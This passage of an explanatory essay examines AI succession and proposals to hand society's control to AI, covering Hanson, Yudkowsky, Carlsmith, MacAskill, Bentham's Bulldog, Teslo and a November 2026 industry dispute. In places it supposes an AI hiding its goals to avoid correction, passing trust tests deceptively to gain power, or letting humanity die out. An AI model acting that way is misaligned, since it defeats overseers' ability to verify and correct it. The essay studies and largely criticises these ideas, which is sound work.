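That is why he attributes much of the fear of AI to fear of change. He asks whether it can matter so much that some descendants will come from "metal and math" instead of from sex and parenting. He adds that people in the past would probably have voted against most of what was coming if they had understood it, as he thinks the public did with nuclear power.

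One reader replied that people fear that everyone will die, which doesn't happen in ordinary change between generations. Hanson answered that people shouldn't be so sure fast-changing human descendants would spare their elders. But unlike an AI, human descendants would need air, water and farmland, so they would have to keep the Earth fit for humans.

The step in his argument from "values will change" to "people should accept it" is also weak. He counts past change as progress, but modern people judge it by the values it gave them. A society that had drifted into enjoying public torture would be equally glad that its ancestors hadn't interfered. If drift would lead to values that people now would find horrible even after careful thought, they have more reason to steer it, whether it comes through AI or through great-grandchildren. Hanson himself worries about drift, and Info-Tech Research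 Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* presents his view that cultural evolution, not technology, may be humanity's biggest existential challenge.

We would learn more by asking whether people in the past would approve of present values if they understood the reasons for them. Aristotle defended slavery partly because he believed some people couldn't run their own lives. If he had met free and educated descendants of slaves, he might have changed his mind.

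### What would people want if they knew more?

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act only where these extrapolated wishes largely agree.

Yudkowsky illustrated extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who understands what Fred wants will give him box B. Similarly, an AI that extrapolated the wishes of ancient Athens might have freed the slaves, although most citizens would have voted to keep them.

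The proposal therefore avoids locking in present opinions, but it still ties the future to present people, because it extrapolates from their wishes. If Aristotle would still have wanted slaves after learning everything relevant, the AI would have counted that wish. Artificial minds that didn't yet exist would have no wishes to count, so their treatment would depend on how much the extrapolated humans cared about them.

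Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on people's wishes converging. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that most people would come to agree on what is good and also be motivated to pursue it, even with advice from superintelligent AI. They think people now agree mainly about means. A hospital, for instance, gives patients less pain, more time with their friends and more of what they want, so people who disagree about what makes a life go well can all support it. But engineers who could design new minds might build what Forethought calls "happiness machines", which would feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. Someone who thinks only feelings matter would want to fill the galaxy with them, while someone who values friendship and knowledge would think that a waste. More information might not settle that dispute, and Yudkowsky's AI would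 have nothing to act on where people's wishes don't converge.

### How far may anyone steer other minds?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith approaches the question through C. S. Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis imagined a generation skilled enough at shaping people to choose the values of everyone who came later. He called its leaders "the conditioners". Lewis thought a teacher who believes in an objective moral law is bound by the law he passes on, like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. The conditioners no longer believe in such a law, so they shape the young as a poultry-keeper raises birds, for purposes the birds know nothing about.

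Carlsmith thinks people alive today could end up in roughly the conditioners' position. Even if the whole world voted on the future's values, the voters would be a tiny fraction of those who had to live with the result. He makes the same point about coherent extrapolated volition, which would give a single generation that influence over the future's values.

But Carlsmith denies that this must be tyranny, even if there is no objective moral law. Suppose someone can cause either Alice or Bob to exist. Alice would want only paperclips, while Bob would love joy and beauty. Choosing Bob does nothing to Alice's mind, because she never exists. Bob is glad to be alive, and Carlsmith considers him as free as anyone, since everybody's values have causes they didn't choose. Breaking into the house of an Alice who already existed and rewiring her brain while she slept would be very different.

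Bob's gladness alone can't justify the choice, however. Carlsmith himself imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. The copies wouldn't complain either, so Carlsmith asks for further safeguards, including fairness and political legitimacy.

AI companies also adjust the same network over and over, rather than simply choosing Bob, and at some point the network may have values that it would rather keep. If such a system has moral standing, Carlsmith thinks that further training could resemble rewiring Alice. He allows this in self-defence. If a Nazi is about to kill five children and the only weapon available is a dart that would permanently make him kind, he thinks it is right to fire it. But he would object to using the dart on a woman who quietly stacks paperclips in her garden, because she isn't harming anyone.

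This partly answers the question of what may bind later minds. People are entitled to insist that artificial minds don't kill, rob or enslave anyone, but once those limits are secure, they have much less right to make the minds share human tastes and ambitions. There may also be a practical reason for restraint, since an AI that expects people to rewrite its goals has a reason to hide them. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that giving AIs some control over their own values could encourage them to cooperate, even if the AIs have no moral standing.

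People can't avoid responsibility for the values of later minds by refusing to shape them. Other people, or chance and natural selection, would then shape those values, and Carlsmith, who points out that nature also produced smallpox, sees no reason to trust them more.

He pictures a good successor as a whole civilization that has become wiser. In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, an interview with Daniel Faggella, he treats AI as tools that could help people think more clearly and do better philosophy. Treating AI as tools suits systems that feel nothing. If some AI systems matter morally, a wiser civilization would have to ask whether it may use them this way.

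### Who would guard a long reflection?

MacAskill also wants people to become wiser before they make permanent choices. He proposes a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people would debate what a good future is. He would rather remove the risk of lock-in, but if it is going to happen anyway, he would prefer values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023).

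He accepts that this is paradoxical. To keep values open, people would have to lock in some rules, such as protections for free speech or limits on any one country's population. Otherwise the societies best at conquest would decide the future, whether or not their values were good.

Hanson objects that a power strong enough to enforce such rules everywhere could also lock in its own values. He thinks expert debate has done little to change values so far, so he expects the reflection to bring small benefits at a large risk. His worry has a precedent in Rome. The early republic appointed dictators for at most six months to deal with emergencies, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

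The danger is smaller if several powers enforce the rules on one another, though they might then fail to enforce them at all. It also matters which rules they make permanent. A rule that protects people's freedom to criticize and leave makes other mistakes easier to find, whereas a rule about what a good life is makes them harder.

### Missing most of the value

MacAskill's Better Futures essays (2025) argue that humanity could survive, become rich and free, and still miss most of what it could have achieved. *No Easy Eutopia* gives an example in which humanity has a 20% risk of extinction and, if it survives, the future has on average only 10% of the best achievable value. The expected value is then 80% of 10%, or 8%. Removing the risk of extinction would raise this to 10%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

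The essay reaches such low figures by treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, such as the treatment of animals, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space. If each of ten factors reaches 80% of its best level, the future has only about 11% of its possible value. Yudkowsky claimed that losing one value could ruin everything, and this argument extends his claim to a case in which nothing has gone badly wrong. But the result depends on multiplying. Averaging the same ten scores would give 80%, and it isn't obvious that worse treatment of animals should make art or friendship worth less.

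*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the factors in this model run from zero to one, so their product can never be negative, even though people could easily create a future worse than nothing. An example from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, shows how this could happen even if every future life was good for the person living it.

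On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse. Suppose the critical level is 5, and a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A life at 3 is then good for that person but makes the world worse.

| Future | Lives | Welfare in each life | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
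|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller population | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion | 950 billion |
| Larger population | 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 billion | −3,000 billion |

Designers who wanted the largest total welfare would choose the trillion lives. On the critical-level view, each of those lives falls 3 below the critical level, so this future is worse than an empty universe. The lives needn't be dreary, since a digital mind that was delighted for an hour and then shut down could have a low score because its life was so short.

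Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. On the total view, enough lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion wonderful lives. On the critical-level view, adding one tormented person at −100 lowers the total by 105, but adding a hundred slightly happy people at 2 lowers it by 300, so it would be better to add the tormented one. While the argument is unsettled, it would be reckless to make either view permanent. Starting with the smaller population keeps more options open, because people can add lives later, but they can't reduce a population of a trillion quickly without killing. Even on the total view, waiting a century would lose little, because a century is a ten-millionth of a billion years.

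*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures must have recognizably human values, with Faggella's hope for a successor radically unlike humans. It suggests that the two sides might compromise, for example by each getting part of space, but not if one side's values already controlled all of it. In a later interview, MacAskill told Wiblin that people shouldn't aim for any particular utopia yet, because making today's best guesses permanent could preserve errors that nobody can see.

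### Making a ranking permanent

The same problem arises for rules about moral standing. If a rule that humans always rank first became permanent, and scientists later proved that digital minds can suffer, people would still have to put minor human conveniences ahead of those minds' agony. A rule that ranked minds by capacity would put humans below any more capable minds. If it measured reasoning and ignored feeling, it might give the highest rank to machines that felt nothing.

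A perfect lock-in would make either rule permanent, so it is more useful to ask which mistake people could undo if the lock-in were imperfect. If humans wrongly ranked themselves first, they would still have the power to change the rule, and some would probably campaign to change it, as free people campaigned against slavery. But they might not see evidence of their mistake, because companies could train digital minds never to complain, and Forethought warns that biased AI advisers might assure everyone that such minds are only tools.

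If people wrongly adopted a ranking by capacity, humans could see the harm clearly because they would be the ones harmed. But they might no longer have the power to stop it, and reversing the ranking would require the highest-ranked minds to give up their own privileges. If those minds had already used their rank to justify letting humanity die out, it would be too late to correct the mistake. A capacity rule is therefore probably harder to reverse than a human-first rule. But a human-first rule could have far more victims, because digital minds may one day outnumber humans many times over.

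Similar reasoning applies to mistakes about which minds have moral standing. A government that bans the torture of a program that turns out to feel nothing has wasted some money and can repeal the ban, but if it allows the torture of a program that does feel, no later law can undo the suffering. Deletion is easier to guard against, because a company can store a model instead of erasing it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storage wouldn't help a model that had suffered while running, but it would let later generations restart one that was wrongly shut down.

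Giving digital minds power is riskier than giving them protection. Forethought describes a future in which digital minds get full voting rights and then multiply until they control most of society. If they turned out to feel nothing, humans would need the new majority's agreement to take the votes back. A government unsure about digital minds could therefore protect them from cruelty immediately but wait much longer to give them the vote. The delay would still wrong them if they deserved a say from the start, and humans would have an interest in prolonging it.

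## Should living people hand control to AI?

Some people want to give AI power deliberately because they expect it to govern better than humans do. In a handover, people go on living, perhaps in more comfort than ever, but AI decides where society is heading. Scott Alexander, an essayist with a large following in Silicon Valley, contrasts handover with successionism in "Against Against Handover" (October 2026). According to Michael Parekh's *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026), Alexander describes successionists as wanting AI to rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests. "Handoverists" put human interests first but think that well-aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best.

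Someone can reject everything successionists believe about better minds and still favour handing control to AI for the benefit of living people, just as a man may ask a lawyer to run his affairs for his own benefit.

### Can people keep full moral standing without being in charge?

Children can't vote, and their parents decide where they live, yet most people think hurting a child is at least as serious as hurting an adult. So a being can have full moral standing without authority over its own future. But children grow up, and humans under a superintelligence would be more like a forty-year-old man whose parents still choose his job and his wife. He would still have full moral standing, and his parents might choose well, but they wouldn't be treating him as an adult.

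The political philosopher Philip Pettit compares the citizens of a benevolent dictatorship, who may be safe and prosperous, to a slave with a kind master. The master never beats the slave but could start tomorrow, so the slave has to keep him happy. Pettit thinks living at someone else's mercy is a loss of freedom even if nothing bad ever happens. Many people under colonial rule felt the same. In the 1940s, Kwame Nkrumah's newspaper in what is now Ghana had the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity."

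Voters who delegate decisions are in a much better position than people under a dictatorship, because they can take those decisions back. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set British interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections, but Parliament could end this by passing a law. Handing control to AI would be similar if people could cancel it, but a permanent handover would be closer to dictatorship.

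Moral standing doesn't depend on being in charge, but it normally gives an adult a claim to a say in how others govern her. An AI that took away that say against her will would wrong her, however well it looked after her. If she gave it up freely, it is less clear that anyone would have wronged her.

Under an AI government, a voter would mainly lose powers she shares with other people, such as the power to remove a bad government. She might not notice the loss, since one vote almost never decides a national election. The AI government could also leave her free to choose her own job and husband.

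### Virtue, competence and speed

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) makes a detailed case for handover, giving three main reasons to expect AIs to make better decisions than people. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote it as a personal guest post during a stay at Forethought.

One reason to hand control to AI is that it could be more virtuous than humans. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, whereas developers can aim directly for honesty and compassion in AI, with no obvious limit on how far it could develop these traits. The blogger thinks AI models are already friendlier and more reflective than people, and would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job.

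Another argument for handing control to AI is competence. A world with superintelligence would face very hard problems, such as dividing up space without wasting its resources on competition, or stopping small groups from threatening whole civilizations. The last argument is speed, since some dangers may develop faster than any human government can respond.

The argument from virtue is the weakest of these. A model that answers moral questions well has not yet had a president's power or temptations, and plenty of people give sensible advice about other people's money but behave badly with their own. The argument from speed is sound, but it only justifies letting AI do tasks that people are too slow to do, as circuit breakers already do, while people keep making the broader decisions.

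Bentham's Bulldog also considers a more modest arrangement, in which AIs advise and humans decide. The objection is that humans would ignore the advice when it mattered most. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it. If a superintelligence told them that wild animal suffering was an enormous moral problem, they probably wouldn't do much about that either.

This may be true, but it makes consent harder to get. Handing over control improves on taking the AI's advice mainly when the AI does something people would have refused to do. The blogger compares this to leaving the future to later generations, whose values may also differ from ours. But nobody has to vote for the next generation to take over, whereas people would have to agree to a handover knowing the AI might overrule them on the questions they cared about most.

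### Six conditions for a handover

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only to AIs that met six conditions:

- There is strong evidence that they have no hidden goals. It could come from good behaviour when they had the chance to misbehave, or from methods of reading their motives in their internal workings.
- They are good at moral philosophy, want to find the truth, and sometimes reach views that people don't hold.
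- They are willing to change their values for good reasons and don't want to lock in the ones they have.
- Their preferences are consistent and stable, which those of current models are not.
- They are intelligent enough for the particular decisions they will make.
- They have done well at less important work, such as running a company, and have then spent a period advising humans on the most important decisions.

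These are sensible conditions, but it would be hard to know whether an AI had met them. An AI seeking power would have reason to pass every test, just as a dishonest clerk may handle small sums perfectly for years so that his employer will trust him with a large one. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) doubts that people could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent.

An AI's ability at moral philosophy would be especially hard to test. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, even one that no human understands, but nothing similar exists for ethics. If an AI reached a moral view that no human shared, philosophers might be unable to tell whether the view was correct. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers about the AIs' abilities, and thinks the problem is difficult but not hopeless.

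The blogger also worries that a company or government could build an AI to serve its own interests and put it in charge. One safeguard would be to require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan. If each of three models approved one bad plan in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve only one bad plan in a thousand. But companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models may well make the same mistakes.

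### Votes for digital minds

A handover could happen gradually. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks one of the best routes would be to give digital minds economic and political rights. If eight billion humans and a hundred billion digital minds each had one vote, humans would have about 7% of the votes. Bentham's Bulldog presents granting these rights as an extension of the liberal tradition, which has given rights to one excluded group after another.

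It is also the blogger's main answer to the charge that handover would disenfranchise humans. Nearly all future minds will probably be digital, so keeping humans in control would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would.

This answer combines two different reasons for giving AIs power, which are that they are wise and that they have interests of their own. Voting rights based on interests would go to every digital mind that could fare well or badly, including foolish and selfish ones, while a wise AI that felt nothing might not qualify. If only minds that met the six conditions could vote, the system would resemble the literacy tests that once kept many Americans from voting, which the liberal tradition now rejects. Giving digital minds rights may be a matter of justice, but it wouldn't reliably put the wisest minds in charge.

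Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that democracy may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions, since nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must vote on which treatments scientists should develop. But knowing how to treat cancer doesn't make specialists the best judges of how much a country should spend on it instead of schools. The right amount depends partly on what the country's people want, which they have some authority to say.

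Finally, the blogger argues that the benefits could outweigh the loss even if having a say is valuable in itself. If digital minds one day vastly outnumber humans, a better government could help billions of them for each human who lost a vote. But this argument would justify disenfranchising any small group whose exclusion did enough good for everyone else, and people who believe in equal political rights usually think those rights exist to prevent this.

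### Alexander's five models

AI could control a small or large part of human life. Alexander describes five models, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh illustrates them as points on a slider that begins with human control.

Two of the names allude to politics. Kemal Atatürk ran Turkey as a one-party state while he built a modern republic, and his party lost power in a free election in 1950, twelve years after his death. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. An AI that did only this could prevent wars while towns kept electing their own councils.

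According to Teslo, Alexander seems to prefer the model he calls God. If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests they could simply ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

He also claims that government is a service. If he is right, people should care mainly about how well it does its job. A woman with a leaking pipe wants a good plumber and doesn't feel oppressed when someone else fixes it.

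This is partly right, since most people would rather have clean water than help decide how it is supplied. But the woman tells the plumber what she wants and can hire someone else if he does it badly. A government also decides what should be done, such as whether to build a motorway or protect the forest in its path. Under the God model, the AI would make those decisions too, and people couldn't replace it if they were unhappy. The night watchman is much closer to an ordinary service, because people would still choose most of their own aims.

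### Would a human veto make things worse?

People could let AI govern but keep the right to veto its decisions. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Whenever the two disagreed, Carlsen would almost certainly be right, so the veto would make him play worse.

A blunder in chess loses at most one game, however, while a government's mistakes can do far more harm than its missed opportunities. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 major decisions, of which 990 are good, and humans can veto any of them. If they wrongly block 5% of the good decisions and catch half of the bad ones, they lose about 50 good decisions to stop five bad ones. The veto is worthwhile if the average bad decision does more than ten times as much harm as blocking a good one, which is plausible if a few of the bad ones would be catastrophic. People could also block fewer good decisions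 by limiting the veto to irreversible ones.

Carlsen and the beginner also both want to win, but a patient and her surgeon may disagree about which risks are worth taking. She may refuse an operation for that reason, and because it is her body, even though the surgeon knows far more about surgery.

A veto slows things down, so it wouldn't work for decisions an AI has to make in seconds. People would have to set rules for those decisions in advance, as they already do for automatic brakes.

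### Teslo on self-determination and consent

Teslo is a scientist and writer who moved to San Francisco in October 2026 and published her essay about three weeks later. It opens with her conversation with someone building AI at a large company. He expected humanity to lose power permanently and told her, "It's not my preferred outcome," but he thought it much better than everyone dying. She was struck that he seemed to regard the matter as settled.

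Her main objection is that even if things go well, people would live comfortably in a civilization whose direction they no longer decide. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to live this way. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would still be useful to one another.

A referendum wouldn't entirely solve the problem of consent. A majority can choose a government for a few years, but a permanent handover would also bind those who voted against it and everyone born later. John Stuart Mill argued that a man can't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. The same argument could apply to a people, with more force because they would also be giving up their descendants' freedom.

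In 1660 an assembly of Denmark's nobles, clergy and townsmen gave the king hereditary power, and he soon made it absolute. Danes lived under absolute kings until 1848, when Frederick VII gave up that power as thousands of people marched on his palace. An AI that didn't need people as soldiers, workers or taxpayers could ignore such a crowd.

But Teslo's objection doesn't rule out every handover. A country could let an AI run its courts for ten years and then vote on whether to continue. People would still be governing themselves, as long as they could really end the arrangement.

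### Could people take control back?

Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to be reversible, with a legal process for returning power to humans. But that process would be useful only if people still knew how to govern.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had not trained for flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Doctors can lose skills in a similar way. At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before they started using AI. A few months after AI was introduced, they found growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it. This wasn't a controlled trial, so something else may have changed at the clinics, but the drop is large for such a short time.

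Governing could suffer even more, because people would probably hand over the hardest decisions first, and those decisions teach judgement. Asking people to review the AI's plans would help only for a while. An experienced minister can spot the weakness in a budget because she has written budgets herself. Her successors, who had only reviewed them, might approve a bad budget and sound just as confident.

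If the AI governed well for thirty years, nobody would notice that humans had lost the ability to govern, and paying thousands of people to practise would look like a waste of money. Yet countries do pay for skills they hope never to use. Switzerland, for example, still trains an army, though it last fought a foreign war in 1815. People could likewise keep running some cities or ministries without AI, accepting somewhat worse results so that some humans would still know how to govern.

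Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control carries a similar risk, because humans have also kept harmful institutions going for a very long time. That is true, but people brought down many of those institutions by refusing to work or fight for them. Refusing may not work against an AI government.

### Is there a stable alternative?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, regards handing control to AI as a bad solution but thinks its critics have nothing better. In his view, every other plan he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI at all, either involves something worse or would soon fall apart. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know people don't want a handover. He describes their approach as "The Plan is No Plan": they talk about doing something democratic and hope that someone will work out the details later.

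Competition is one reason human control might be unstable. If one company waits for people to approve its AI's decisions and another doesn't, the second will move faster. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organizations end up giving more and more of themselves to building AI, whatever their original goals.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that people instead use aligned AIs to monitor other AIs. The aligned AIs would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's essay but points out that the plan requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

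Mowshowitz's challenge is fair when applied to critics who expect to build a mind far more capable than humanity and still give it orders. It is less of a problem for critics who would rather not build one. A treaty against superintelligence would be difficult to reach and enforce, but keeping humans in charge of a superintelligence for centuries would be difficult too. The lack of a stable alternative so far also doesn't mean that people should accept a handover. They have been looking for only a few years, and delay would give them more time.

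### The dispute of November 2026

The argument about handover became a public quarrel between AI companies in November 2026.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Lauren Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than them in every field. He denied that this future was inevitable and urged the industry to change course. Meta itself plans to develop superintelligence, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued in August that delivering it to everyone was the best way to keep power balanced. If Wang is right that people couldn't control such a mind, it isn't clear how giving it to everyone would keep power balanced.

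Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", Amanda Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He also said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to lose all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

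Neither man named Anthropic. In *Scoop*, on November 25, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) linked their remarks to a view she described as common inside the company, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed sources told her that "some employees" had reached a consensus that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. Their account doesn't show how many employees agree.

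Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he said that when lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AIs share out resources according to what the AIs think makes sense to reward in people. An Anthropic slide, which came to light in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

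In late 2024 Amodei said that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give orders to humans and other AIs. The Straits Times quotes this as a general prediction, which makes it sound more alarming, but Mills explains that Amodei was talking about research groups, where a professor now supervises graduate students.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day, denying that he believed people should "surrender human free will" to AI and calling the suggestion absurd. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared handing government to AI with accepting an autocrat because he was efficient.

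He distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he said that giving AI more independence in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. But he would slow or stop some uses of AI, for example to limit the damage to jobs, and he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one advanced model after another entirely by itself.

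Axios stood by its report. The report and Amodei's denial can both be true, because the report said some employees wanted to hand over authority, while Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will. Mowshowitz calls Axios's framing uncharitable and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) writes that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

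Amodei's distinction is useful, but the two categories overlap. When an AI decides whether a family gets housing benefit, it completes a task and also exercises a small part of the government's power. If officials in every department always accepted AI decisions, AI would be governing even though nobody had voted for a handover. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a similar fear that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

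Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. These companies all sell AI that does more and more work without people, and all have reasons to reassure the public. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing decisions to AI is feeding a backlash. Their public statements would be more informative if each company said which decisions it will never leave to AI and who could stop the company from changing its mind.

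### How many people want a handover?

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big companies supports some form of handover, and that support is higher among people in core roles at those companies. This is an impression based on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, and people who talk to a curious writer may not be typical. Williams and Parekh both repeat the figure, but this adds no evidence for it. Dean Ball, who works for a competitor of Anthropic, describes handover as an extremely common view in AI safety circles, but this is also an impression.

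Polls are better evidence of public opinion because they put the same question to a sample chosen to represent the public. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control and 64% thought it was developing too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Justin Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently.

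These questions aren't quite about handover, because someone can want slower progress and still trust an aligned AI to govern one day. The term "human control" is also vague enough to satisfy both Amodei and Altman.

Other polls come closer. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions one in which a large majority would reject a carefree life as well-kept pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. If the question used the word "pets", that probably put some people off. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that people in Silicon Valley hope for, and *Building an unpopular world* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) reports that respondents don't find those futures desirable.

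Mowshowitz's alternative seems to be more popular. Over half of the US voters in an October survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all, according to Nicole Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

According to polls, a company that handed control of society to AI now would be doing it without the consent of most Americans, and nobody has asked most people in the rest of the world. Polls can't determine whether a handover would be good, and people may change their minds if AI starts curing diseases that doctors can't.
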